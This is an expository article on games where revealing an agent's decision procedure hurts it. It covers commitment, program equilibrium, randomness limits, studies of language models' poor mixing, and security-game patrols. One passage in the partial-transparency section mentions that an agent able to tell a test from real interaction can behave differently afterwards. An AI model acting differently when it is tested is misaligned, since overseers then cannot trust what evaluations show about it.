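# Games in which revealing one's own decision procedure is a strategic disadvantage

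## What it means to reveal a decision procedure

An agent's decision procedure is whatever determines its choices. For ordinary software, this is the source code. For a neural network, it is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For a company, it may be a written policy. For an algorithm that changes its prices as it gains experience, it includes the learning rule. An agent is readable if another party, the reader, can inspect the procedure, run a copy of it or predict its output in some other way, and opaque if not.

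An agent often benefits when others can read its decision procedure, because people are more willing to deal with something they can check. In some games, though, the reader benefits instead, and the agent would have earned more by staying opaque. Telling these cases apart requires some vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose.

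### A game in four cells

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a very small game in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A player uses a pure strategy when it chooses an action outright, and a mixed strategy when it chooses at random, for example Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. The probabilities are the player's policy, and the action selected at random is the draw. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own.

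The row player gets one unit more from Up than from Down, whichever column the other player picks. The column player can work this out, and the best response to Up is Left. So the only equilibrium is Up and Left, with a payoff of 1 each.

Now suppose the row player can make a commitment, meaning a choice it can't later change. If the row player commits to Down and the column player sees this, the column player's best response is Right, and the row player gets 2 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower sees the commitment and best-responds. Announcing Down without committing to it achieves nothing, as Conitzer notes, because the row player would still gain 1 by switching back to Up, and the column player knows it. The leader therefore needs a way to make its choice both binding and visible. Readable source code can do this, provided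 that the code the follower reads is the code that will run.

The row player can do better still by committing to a policy of playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. Right still gives the column player a slightly higher expected payoff than Left (0.51 against 0.49), so the row player expects 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. Moving the probabilities closer to one half brings this arbitrarily close to 2.5. But this depends on the column player seeing the policy and not the draw. A column player who could see the random bits behind the draw would answer Up with Left and Down with Right. The row player's average would then drop by nearly a whole unit, to 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 2 = 1.51, which is worse than simply committing to Down.

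### Programs that read each other

The standard argument for transparency uses the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so if they play only once, both defect and get 1. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on the one-shot game, and all but the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

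In an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player can do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with themselves. A player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

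Suppose both players submit it. The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player now substitutes any other program at all, the texts no longer match and the remaining copy defects. Against a defector the best available payoff is 1, and 1 is less than 3, so the substitution does not pay. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable, in a game with no second round and no outside enforcement. (The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper; Conitzer and Oesterheld also credit McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998.)

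Renaming a variable is enough to break the match. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider the equilibrium too fragile to be of much practical use, since two organisations with different purposes will normally run different code. Later constructions depend on the opponent's behaviour instead of its text. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a program that searches, up to some maximum length, for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, and two copies with a large enough search limit cooperate, although each seems to be waiting for the other. Oesterheld (2019) proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its action. The small probability keeps two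 such programs from simulating each other forever.

For a long time this was theory about handwritten programs, but language models can now do much of the work of reading such code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers scrambled every name in the code.

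*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used short documents in plain English as strategies instead of code. A language model read both players' documents and decided whether the player in charge of the money would share it or take it all. Of nine strategies, the one that shared with exactly those who would share with it came first, "always share" came eighth, and "always take" came last. The payoffs favored cooperation, since receiving one share made up for giving about five. "Always share" still ranked low, because a document that promises to share with everyone gives other players no reason to share back.

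Transparency can therefore help, but only if each player can read the other's program. Suppose that only the column player can read. The row player's program then has nothing to respond to, so it amounts to a fixed action or a fixed policy. The column player reads it and defects anyway, because defecting always gives a higher payoff. The row player expects this and defects as well, so both get 1, as they would if neither could read the other's program.

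Mutual reading also doesn't guarantee a good result for everyone. Tennenholtz proved, more generally, that a program equilibrium exists for every outcome that the players' strategies can produce and that gives each player at least its threat point, the payoff to which the others can hold it down. In the prisoner's dilemma the threat point is 1, so mutual reading cannot leave anyone worse off than mutual defection. In Conitzer's four-cell game, the column player gets 1 when neither player can read the other, but the row player can hold it to 0.5 by mixing Up and Down equally. There is therefore a program equilibrium in which the row player does so, the column player answers Right, and the payoffs are 2.5 for the row player and 0.5 for the column player.

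### What a reader may learn

"Seeing the procedure" can mean quite different things. A reader may learn any of the following:

- The draw: which action the agent is going to take this time.
- The policy: the probabilities with which the agent chooses, but not how chance will fall.
- The rule of response: how the agent's action will depend on what it sees or predicts of the other player.
- The preferences: what the agent wants and how badly, including its reservation price (the most a buyer would pay, or the least a seller would accept).
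- The honesty or, more broadly, the type of the agent: private facts about it that others could otherwise only guess, such as whether it ever lies.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between draw and policy with robots that play rock-paper-scissors. If a robot picks each action with probability one third, an opponent gains nothing by learning its policy but can win every time by learning its draw. If the owner instead chooses at random between a robot that only plays rock, one that only plays paper and one that only plays scissors, the chosen robot's policy also reveals its action.

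An observer can also learn one of the other items without learning the rest. Someone who runs a neural network many times may get a good estimate of its policy and still not know what it is optimising. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that machine learning routinely leaves even an agent's builders unsure of its goals.

### What counts as a disadvantage

Readability is a strategic disadvantage if an agent's equilibrium payoff is lower when the other party can read the agent than when it cannot. The agent's options and preferences must be the same in both versions of the game.

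Comparing payoffs in equilibrium lets both sides adjust. An agent that knows it has a reader may choose a different policy, so the comparison counts only the loss it cannot avoid by adjusting. A guessing game from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates the calculation. Two players each pick a whole number from 1 to N. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first 1; otherwise, the first pays the second 1. With N = 10 and no reading, both pick at random, and the second player expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the first player can see the second player's draw for free, the numbers always match and the second player gets −1. The disadvantage is 1.8, whichever number the second player picks.

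This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games are easy to compare because, as *Value-based distance between the information structures* (2019) notes, the equilibrium payoff is unique and a player is better off when the opponent's information gets worse. Kovařík and colleagues similarly prove that in a zero-sum game, a player whose decision procedure can be read never gets a higher payoff than it would if it were opaque, however much is deducted from the reader's payoff for reading it.

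Outside zero-sum games, learning more can lower a player's own equilibrium payoff. Economists call the change in that payoff the value of information. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points to games in which it is negative even though there is only one equilibrium before the player learns more and only one after, so the loss does not depend on which equilibrium is chosen. A player who reads another's decision procedure can therefore end up worse off, and the effect on that player's payoff has to be worked out separately from the effect on the readable agent's.

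Many games also have several equilibria, so a claim of disadvantage must specify which ones it compares. In the prisoner's dilemma with mutual reading, for example, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Transparency there makes a payoff of 3 possible without ruling out a payoff of 1. Kovařík and colleagues show that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether reading adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game, so there is probably no quick test that works for all games.

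It also matters who decided on the disclosure. Critch and colleagues mention a model by Kalai and others in which designers choose whether to make their agents open-source. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), which studies agents that simulate their interaction together, predicts that players would use joint simulation only if each expected to gain, since each would have to take deliberate steps to make it work. An owner can also make an agent harder to analyze by obscuring its design, or easier by paying part of the reader's costs. An owner who understands the game and has a free choice will not disclose at a loss, so the disadvantage arises mainly when disclosure is forced (by a leak, donors or a regulator, for example) or when the owner has misjudged the game.

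### Why the question arises for software

People cannot hand over a listing of their own decision procedure for someone else to check. Institutions can do so in part, through bylaws and published rules. Software is easy to share in this way, and Hadfield and Koh list the ability to condition play on each other's source code as one way AI agents may differ strategically from humans. Others can also run an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and watch what it does. Copying is normal for software, as Conitzer and Oesterheld stress, so different people may well use copies of the same agent. A company could then rehearse against its own copy of the agent it is about to face.

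Today's AI agents can usually read each other's decision procedures only in part. Their closest equivalent to source code is their weights, which are far harder to interpret than a short program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) argues that full transparency is often unrealistic, while partial transparency is commonplace. Even a single similarity score can change how agents play. When Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player was to them, six always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. But Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise, so a change in behaviour does not prove that an agent has learned anything true about its opponent.

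The effect of partially reading a program depends on how far the reading constrains what the program can do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player could make its program take any action without changing anything the other program observes, the pure equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, as if neither program could read the other. They give the practical example of testing, where an agent that can tell a test from the real interaction is free to behave differently afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) list the same weakness alongside a cruder one, that the other side may supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

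## Matching pennies: staying unpredictable when the code is public

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin at the same time, heads or tails up. The first player (the matcher) wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 to the second if they differ. Because one player's gain is always the other's loss, the players can't benefit from trusting each other to cooperate, and the case for readable programs in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't apply. All that matters is how much a program loses when its opponent can predict it.

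Suppose a program plays as the second player and shows heads with probability p, and the matcher has read its code. If the matcher always plays heads, it wins a fraction p of the rounds and loses the rest, for an average payoff of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 per round. Always playing tails gives 1 − 2p. The matcher chooses whichever is larger, so the program loses an average of |2p − 1| per round.

| Probability of heads in the code | Reader's best response | Program's average loss per round |
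|---|---|---|
| 1 (always heads) | Heads | 1 |
| 0.6 | Heads | 0.2 |
| 0.5 (a fair coin) | Either | 0 |

When neither player can read the other's code, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to toss fair coins, which gives each an expected payoff of 0. A program that tosses a fair coin has the same expected payoff when its code is public.

### Why an optimal policy can be public

John von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write u(x, y) for the agent's expected payoff when the agent uses policy x and its opponent uses policy y. The theorem states that

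max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

On the left, the agent chooses its policy first, and the opponent sees it and picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent has to go first. The two sides are equal, so going second gives no advantage when both play optimally. Their common number is called the value of the game. An agent that uses the policy on the left can therefore publish it and still expect the full value. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) conclude in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* that every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives each player exactly the lowest payoff the other could force on it.

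The safe policy isn't always an even split. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, use a lopsided version of the game in which the matcher plays for $1.50 whenever it shows heads and for $1.00 whenever it shows tails. If it shows heads with probability p, it expects 2.5p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2.5p against tails. Both are zero at p = 0.4, so the matcher can safely announce that it will play heads 40% of the time. If it announces a fair coin instead, the opponent plays tails and takes 25 cents a round. (Heads is the more exciting option for the matcher, and it should play heads less than half the time. Language models do badly on this sort of thing, as described below.)

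### The policy and the draw

The theorem protects an agent whose reader sees the probabilities. It offers nothing against a reader who sees the coin. Take the rock-paper-scissors robots from the previous section. Kovařík and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, call the one that randomises as it plays Uniform-bot, and the single-move robots, from which the owner secretly picks one at random, Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot. With 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the opponent's average winnings are:

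| What the opponent knows | Against Uniform-bot | Against a secretly chosen single-move robot |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's habits only | 0 | 0 |
| The policy of the robot in front of it | 0 | 1 |
| The robot's draw | 1 | 1 |

The owner of the single-move robots randomised too early, so the program already contained the chosen move when the opponent read it. The same problem arises with any randomness an owner uses up before the opponent reads the code. A company might train ten different agents and deploy one at random, or shuffle a table of moves and compile it into the software. Either method would confuse an opponent who has to guess from outside, but not one who has a copy of the finished product. Randomness protects against a reader only if the random bits are generated after the reading, or at least kept out of what the reader gets.

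When the reader can see the draw, the agent has no good reply. In the previous section's guessing game, where the reader wins by matching the agent's number, seeing the draw raises the reader's expected payoff by 2 − 2/N when there are N numbers. For N = 2 the game is matching pennies and the gain is 1, and the gain approaches 2 as N grows. Learning only the policy gains the reader nothing at any N, provided the agent picks each number with equal probability.

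The 2023 proof by Kovařík and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, shows that being readable never helps an agent in a zero-sum game. It also shows that the option to read never leaves the reader below the game's value, however much reading subtracts from its payoff, since the reader can ignore the option and play its old optimal policy. But the amount subtracted doesn't go to the agent. If seeing the draw in matching pennies reduces the reader's payoff by 0.5, the reader still chooses to see it and nets 0.5, while the agent loses the full 1.

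In a zero-sum game, a player can gain from learning a fact privately but lose if the same fact is announced to both players. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives an example in which the payoffs depend on which of two states the world is in. When the states are equally likely, the first player's equilibrium payoff is 1/3 if neither player learns the state, 1/2 if only the first player learns it, and 1/4 if both do.

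Outside zero-sum games, being able to predict another player's random choices can hurt the predictor too. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people can start a business together and earn 100 each, but one of them must then lock the profit behind a four-letter password, which the other may try to guess. A wrong guess leads to jail, so a blind guess isn't worth the risk. But a partner who can predict the random choice will know the password and take the money, so the person who sets the password refuses the venture and neither earns the 100. Kovařík and colleagues later pointed out that the problem goes away if the partner can read only the policy, "pick a password at random", and not the password it produces.

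### Where private randomness comes from

Private randomness means random bits that an agent produces when it acts and that a reader of its code can't see or reproduce. The bits have to come from outside the code, because a deterministic program gives the same output to anyone who runs it with the same inputs.

Physical noise is one source of randomness. Kovařík and colleagues cite work on quantum generators and a physical generator that produces 4.5 gigabits a second as examples of randomness that a simulator could not predict. Matching pennies uses one bit a round, so with hardware like this, supply is not a serious constraint.

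The usual alternative in software is a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short random number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The algorithm can be public if the seed is secret. A seed written into the source code is useless against a reader, for the same reason that Rock-bot is. Even if the seed is properly hidden, a thousand rounds of play from a 100-bit seed contain only 100 bits of real randomness, and the reader might be able to use the rounds already played to predict the next ones.

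A program needs n random bits to play n rounds of matching pennies safely. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) showed that if it has only (1 − γ)n bits, an opponent who reads its code and has unlimited computing time can win at least γ per round on average. For instance, a program that plays 100 rounds with 60 random bits can lose at least 40 in total to such an opponent.

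The reader lists everything the program could do, with one entry for each possible setting of the hidden bits. In each round it bets on the play that most of the remaining entries predict, sees the actual play, and crosses out the entries that predicted a different one. If a share q of the entries is in the majority, the reader expects to win 2q − 1 and to learn −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits about the seed. The sum of these is exactly 1 when the entries are evenly split, since the reader then expects to win nothing but learns one bit, and when they all agree, since it then wins 1 but learns nothing. In between, the sum is more than 1. Expected winnings and learning therefore total at least 100 over 100 rounds. There are only 60 bits to learn, so the reader's expected winnings are at least 40. This bound is the same whether the program uses its hidden bits early, late or throughout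 the game.

The difficulty is the length of the list, which has about 10¹⁸ entries with 60 hidden bits and doubles with each further bit. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also consider players that must run in polynomial time, meaning that their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The result then depends on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient method can reverse, except with negligible probability. If they exist, a program can stretch n^δ random bits, for any δ above zero, into n plays that no polynomial-time reader can tell from coin tosses. With δ = 1/2, that would be a thousand bits for a million rounds, although the theorem only holds for large enough n. The proof is by contradiction. A reader that regularly beat the sequence could serve as a test that distinguishes it from real coin tosses, but a good generator by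 definition passes every such test.

If one-way functions don't exist, some efficient predictor will guess the next play better than chance, so a short seed no longer keeps the player unpredictable. Hubáček and colleagues extend this to all repeated two-player zero-sum games. Without one-way functions, an efficient reader can gradually reconstruct the hidden randomness and earn more than the game's value. Their theorem guarantees only a small edge, whereas a reader with unlimited computing time can win in proportion to the shortage of randomness. They call the existence of one-way functions "the major open problem of cryptography". The safety of a public program with a hidden seed therefore depends on an assumption that most of cryptography shares but nobody has proved.

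An agent with very few random bits can still protect itself by computing more than its reader. Budinich and Fortnow show, under a further assumption about hard problems, that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for n rounds if the reader's computing time stays below a known power of n and the agent can run for a larger power of n. For a million rounds, log₂ n is about 20, so the seed could be some small multiple of 20 bits long. A reader with enough time could try every seed of that length, so the protection lasts only as long as the agent is right about how much computing the reader can do.

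Some repeated games need less randomness. Hubáček and colleagues prove that if, for each player, some equilibrium gives a payoff strictly higher than the lowest the others can force on that player, then the repeated game has an equilibrium in which the number of random bits doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Players in these games have something to lose, so the threat of ending a good arrangement can replace the secrecy needed in matching pennies.

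### Language models that have to toss a coin

A language model seems to have private randomness built in. To write each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every possible token and samples one using random numbers the computer supplies at that moment. Someone with the weights and the prompt can work out these probabilities but not which token will come up. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. So at ordinary temperatures the draw is private, and the model's safety from exploitation depends on its policy, meaning the probabilities it gives each move.

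West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured how exploitable the models' policies were. The models played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the probabilities of the model's next move and chose the best counter. In a second game, the model hid in one of several places and the program searched the most likely one. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model, which had only its initial training on text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The table shows wins minus losses per 100 rounds for three of the 70-billion-parameter models. Tulu-SFT's further training used only example answers.

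| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even choice | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

An opponent who could read these models' policies could exploit every one of them. At rock-paper-scissors, the instruction-tuned version that people use lost more than three times as much as the base model. The instruction-tuned models also grew more predictable after a win or a tie, as people tend to. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same pattern more widely. In every model family they could compare, the instruction-tuned model was worse at sampling than its base model, and the gap widened with each later stage of training.

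In the lopsided matching pennies described above, the models worked out the correct mix in their reasoning but didn't carry it out, so a lack of game theory doesn't explain their failure. When Yang and Zhang asked models to answer "1" with a probability of 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum made essentially no difference.

More recent models do the same. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash (none of them its maker's strongest model) along with three open-weight models. In his version of matching pennies, the model's prize for matching on one action, Top, is k times a base prize. The opponent's prizes don't change with k. A player's equilibrium mix has to keep the opponent indifferent, so the model should play Top half the time however large k becomes. At k = 8,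 all six models, when allowed to reason first, played Top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers. (Human subjects in an earlier experiment managed 96%.)

This habit costs the model money. With a base prize of $100, equilibrium play at k = 8 is worth $187.50 to the model. An opponent who knows the habit always picks the other column, and the model then gets between $100 and $105. In many of the replies that Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single action anyway. In one, it noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin and went on, "But since I have to pick one".

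At k = 2, where the game is symmetric, Gemma 4 picked the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 answers, and the other models were nearly as consistent. An opponent who knew the wording of the prompt would have won almost every round. This doesn't show up in the averages because Foster varied the order of the two actions, so the models' choices came out at about half and half overall, as they would in perfect play.

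In repeated play, a model can also be predictable even when it plays each action half the time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older open models play 50 rounds of matching pennies, with the 50/50 solution stated in the prompt. The three larger models played the two actions in the right proportions, but they did so by alternating between them at high rates. In some runs without random sampling, one player won every round even though both played each action exactly half the time. Foster found a similar pattern when he showed six models their own earlier choices and asked for an even mix. Five of them switched actions 80% to 99% of the time, and all 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each action. Fair coin tosses would produce that split in about 12 of 48 sequences.

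In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) prompted models to make their own randomness by writing out a random string and then computing the answer from it, for example by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder after division by the number of options. With a target of 30% heads and 70% tails, DeepSeek-R1 came about as close to the target as an ordinary pseudo-random generator. In rock-paper-scissors against ten bots designed to exploit patterns, a model using the method scored close to zero on average over 100-game matches, while the same model with a simple prompt lost consistently.

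Those bots saw only past moves, but a reader of the decision procedure sees more. Anyone who gets the model's reasoning before it moves can add up the characters too and predict the move. Misaki and Akiba also found that long reasoning produces complicated strings even at temperature zero. That doesn't keep the strings secret, because at that setting a reader with the weights and the full prompt can in principle rerun the model and get the same string.

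The more obvious fix is an outside random-number tool, which Foster tested. When he told the models which probabilities to use, the tool cut their average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less, about what exact play would produce in samples of that size. In the game itself, the models had to choose the probabilities and decide whether to use the tool. Haiku used it in nearly every decision. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at the higher values of k, where the tempting prize was larger and the tool would have helped most.

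Foster then let an imaginary opponent learn from half of each model's answers and tested it on the other half. Even when the models had the tool available, the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six, and had no detectable edge against the other two, Haiku and Luna. He suggests that an owner who knows the right mix should prescribe it and supply the tool, rather than leave both decisions to the model. This matters more for a widely used model, because an opponent who has studied one copy may be able to use what it learned against others running under similar prompts.

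## Airport patrols: announcing a randomised defence

An airport has more places to protect than officers to protect them, and an attacker can watch for weeks before choosing a target, so a fixed routine is easy to get around. From 2007, as Conitzer (2016) recounts in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California built programs that randomise patrols for police and security agencies. At Los Angeles International Airport, ARMOR helped the police decide where to set up checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and which terminals the bomb-sniffing dogs should patrol. IRIS helped assign armed marshals to US commercial flights. Later systems planned port patrols for the US Coast Guard, fare inspections on public transport and patrols against poachers.

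Papers from 2025 and 2026 cite these systems as established successes and extend the model to new problems. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) applies it to drone attacks, *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) to network monitoring, and *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) to allocating limited resources for AI safety.

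The usual model assumes that the attacker knows the defender's policy but not which patrols were drawn that day. Conitzer gives the standard reason, which is that the defender has to act every day while the attacker can wait and watch, so the attacker can learn the defender's probabilities whether or not the defender publishes them.

### The security game

In a security game, a defender has fewer guards than targets, and an attacker picks one target. The defender's policy gives each target a coverage probability c, the chance that a guard is there on a given day. The attacker's expected payoff from a target is

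c × (payoff if guarded) + (1 − c) × (payoff if unguarded),

and the defender's has the same form with the defender's own payoffs. The model requires that a guard at the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. It doesn't require a zero-sum game. An attacker may care about a target's propaganda value, for example, which may matter much less to the defender.

Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets, which are worth 2 and 1 to the attacker if unguarded and nothing if guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard is at the first target with probability p, the attacker expects to gain 2(1 − p) by attacking it and p by attacking the second. Both equal 2/3 when p = 2/3. Any other p raises one of them above 2/3, so the defender can't hold the attacker below 2/3, whether or not the policy is published.

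If the day's guard post leaks, the attacker goes to the other target and gains 1 on two-thirds of days and 2 on the rest, an average of 4/3. A defender who knows the post will leak should always guard the first target, which limits the attacker's gain to 1.

| What the attacker knows | Chance that the guard is at the first target | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | 2/3 | 2/3 |
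| The day's post, and the defender doesn't expect this | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| The day's post, and the defender expects this | 1 | 1 |

No random policy can improve on the last row. As *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* points out, an attacker who sees each draw responds to it separately, so a random policy earns only the average of what its possible draws would earn, which can't exceed what the best draw would earn.

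### What a defender can gain by announcing

In a zero-sum game the defender can publish its policy safely but gains nothing by doing so. In other games it may gain a good deal. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a leader who commits to a mixed policy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game without commitment. The leader can always commit to its equilibrium policy. The follower's equilibrium reply is still a best response, so the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff, provided that the follower settles any ties in the leader's favour. The leader can also choose a different commitment if that gives it a higher payoff.

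*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the gain with the four-cell game from the first section, in which commitment raises the row player's payoff from 1 to 2.5. The 2.5 assumes that the column player breaks ties in the row player's favour. When Up and Down are equally likely, the column player is indifferent between Left and Right, and if it chose Left the row player would get only 0.5.

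The row player can avoid the tie by stopping just short of one half, and in almost all games a leader can use small adjustments like this to get as close as it likes to the payoff it would have with friendly tie-breaking. But the adjustment leaves little room for error. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that if the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best commitment is almost certainly of one of two kinds. Either it is a pure strategy, or it is a mixed one at which the follower has another, equally good reply that is worse for the leader. A follower who is slightly careless may then do the leader real damage. (In zero-sum games this can't happen, since replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.)

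Followers who learn by watching will make small errors. Suppose the column player has seen 100 past actions and treats their frequencies as the true probabilities. If the row player uses Up with probability 0.49, Up will outnumber Down in about 38% of records, and the column player will then answer Left. This lowers the row player's expected payoff from 2.49 to about 1.7. If the row player instead uses Up with probability 0.4, it can get at most 2.4, but Up will outnumber Down in less than 2% of records, so the expected payoff is about 2.37.

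*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) shows that this is typical of non-zero-sum games in which the ideal commitment is mixed. A leader who shifts its commitment slightly to the safe side gets close to the ideal payoff as the follower's observations accumulate. The paper also shows that a leader can gain little by misleading the follower about its policy. In these games the leader mostly wants the follower to learn its policy correctly, and readable source code would reveal it better than a hundred days of surveillance.

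### Attackers who can't watch

Some attackers won't know the policy, because surveillance is costly and undercover officers are hard to spot. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* acknowledges that its attackers probably couldn't work out the defender's policy by watching, but assumes that they know it anyway because underestimating them would be riskier. Korzhyk and colleagues examine whether this assumption is cautious by asking whether the policy a defender would announce is also good against an attacker who can't see it.

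The best policy to announce is provably also an equilibrium policy for the game in which neither side can observe the other, under two conditions. The attacker attacks only one target, and a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group. In the game without observation, the defender's equilibrium policies are exactly those that hold the attacker to the lowest possible payoff. The best policy to announce must also hold the attacker to that minimum. If it didn't, the defender could rearrange its guards so that all the attacker's favourite targets had more coverage and were still the favourites. The attacker would then choose among the same targets and run into a guard more often, so the original policy can't have been the best.

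The Los Angeles patrols meet the second condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers a single place, but air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete tours, usually out and back. In principle a marshal could travel one leg as an ordinary passenger, but would have to be committed to not intervening if that flight were hijacked, and the attacker would have to believe it.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker is never interested in 3 or 4. The other two have these payoffs, with the guarded case first:

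| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 or 9 | −2 or −3 |
| Attacker | 2 or 5 | 3 or 4 |

The defender does far better in this game when the attacker can see its policy. It would much rather have the attack fall on target 1 than on target 2. If it announces that the guard will cover the first pair (targets 1 and 2) half the time, both targets are worth 3.5 to the attacker, who breaks the tie by choosing target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. On the other half of the days, the guard covers places nobody would attack. If the attacker can't see the policy, the defender has no reason to send the guard there and always covers the first pair. The attacker can work this out and chooses target 2, which pays 3 while target 1 pays 2, and the defender gets −2.

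The result also fails when an attacker can strike several targets at once. In another of their examples, one guard faces two simultaneous attacks on three targets. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. For each of the other two, the loss is 3 unguarded and nothing guarded. If the defender announces that the guard will be at the first target two-thirds of the time, both attacks go to the other two targets and the expected loss is 5. Without an announcement, guarding the first target would deter nobody and save only 1, so in equilibrium the guard is always at one of the other two. The first target is then attacked every time, and the expected loss is 12.5.

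To find out how common such games are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When there was one attack and guards had to cover two or three targets together, the announced policy was wrong in fewer than 6% of games against an attacker who couldn't see it. That share fell to zero as the number of possible schedules grew, which is reassuring for the air marshals. With two or three simultaneous attacks, the announced policy was wrong much more often in almost every setting, so defenders in those games need to know whether the attacker can see their policy.

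Often the attacker can see only part of the policy, such as the uniformed guards but not the hidden cameras. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer gives an example in which the defender's utility is 6.5 if the attacker can tell all its actions apart, 3.5 if some of them look alike and 2 if they all do. The defender can't build a reputation for choosing the action that is worse for itself when two actions look alike, because nobody could catch it switching to the other, so it loses the benefit of committing to that choice.

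### What to keep secret

A defender may also want to hide how many guards it has, which is part of its type. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) describes a police station with one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the rest. It protects districts A and B, each worth 12 to an attacker, and district C, worth 2. The game is zero-sum. If the police reveal how many units they have, their expected payoff is −6 on days with one unit and −1.5 on days with two, when they cover A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4.

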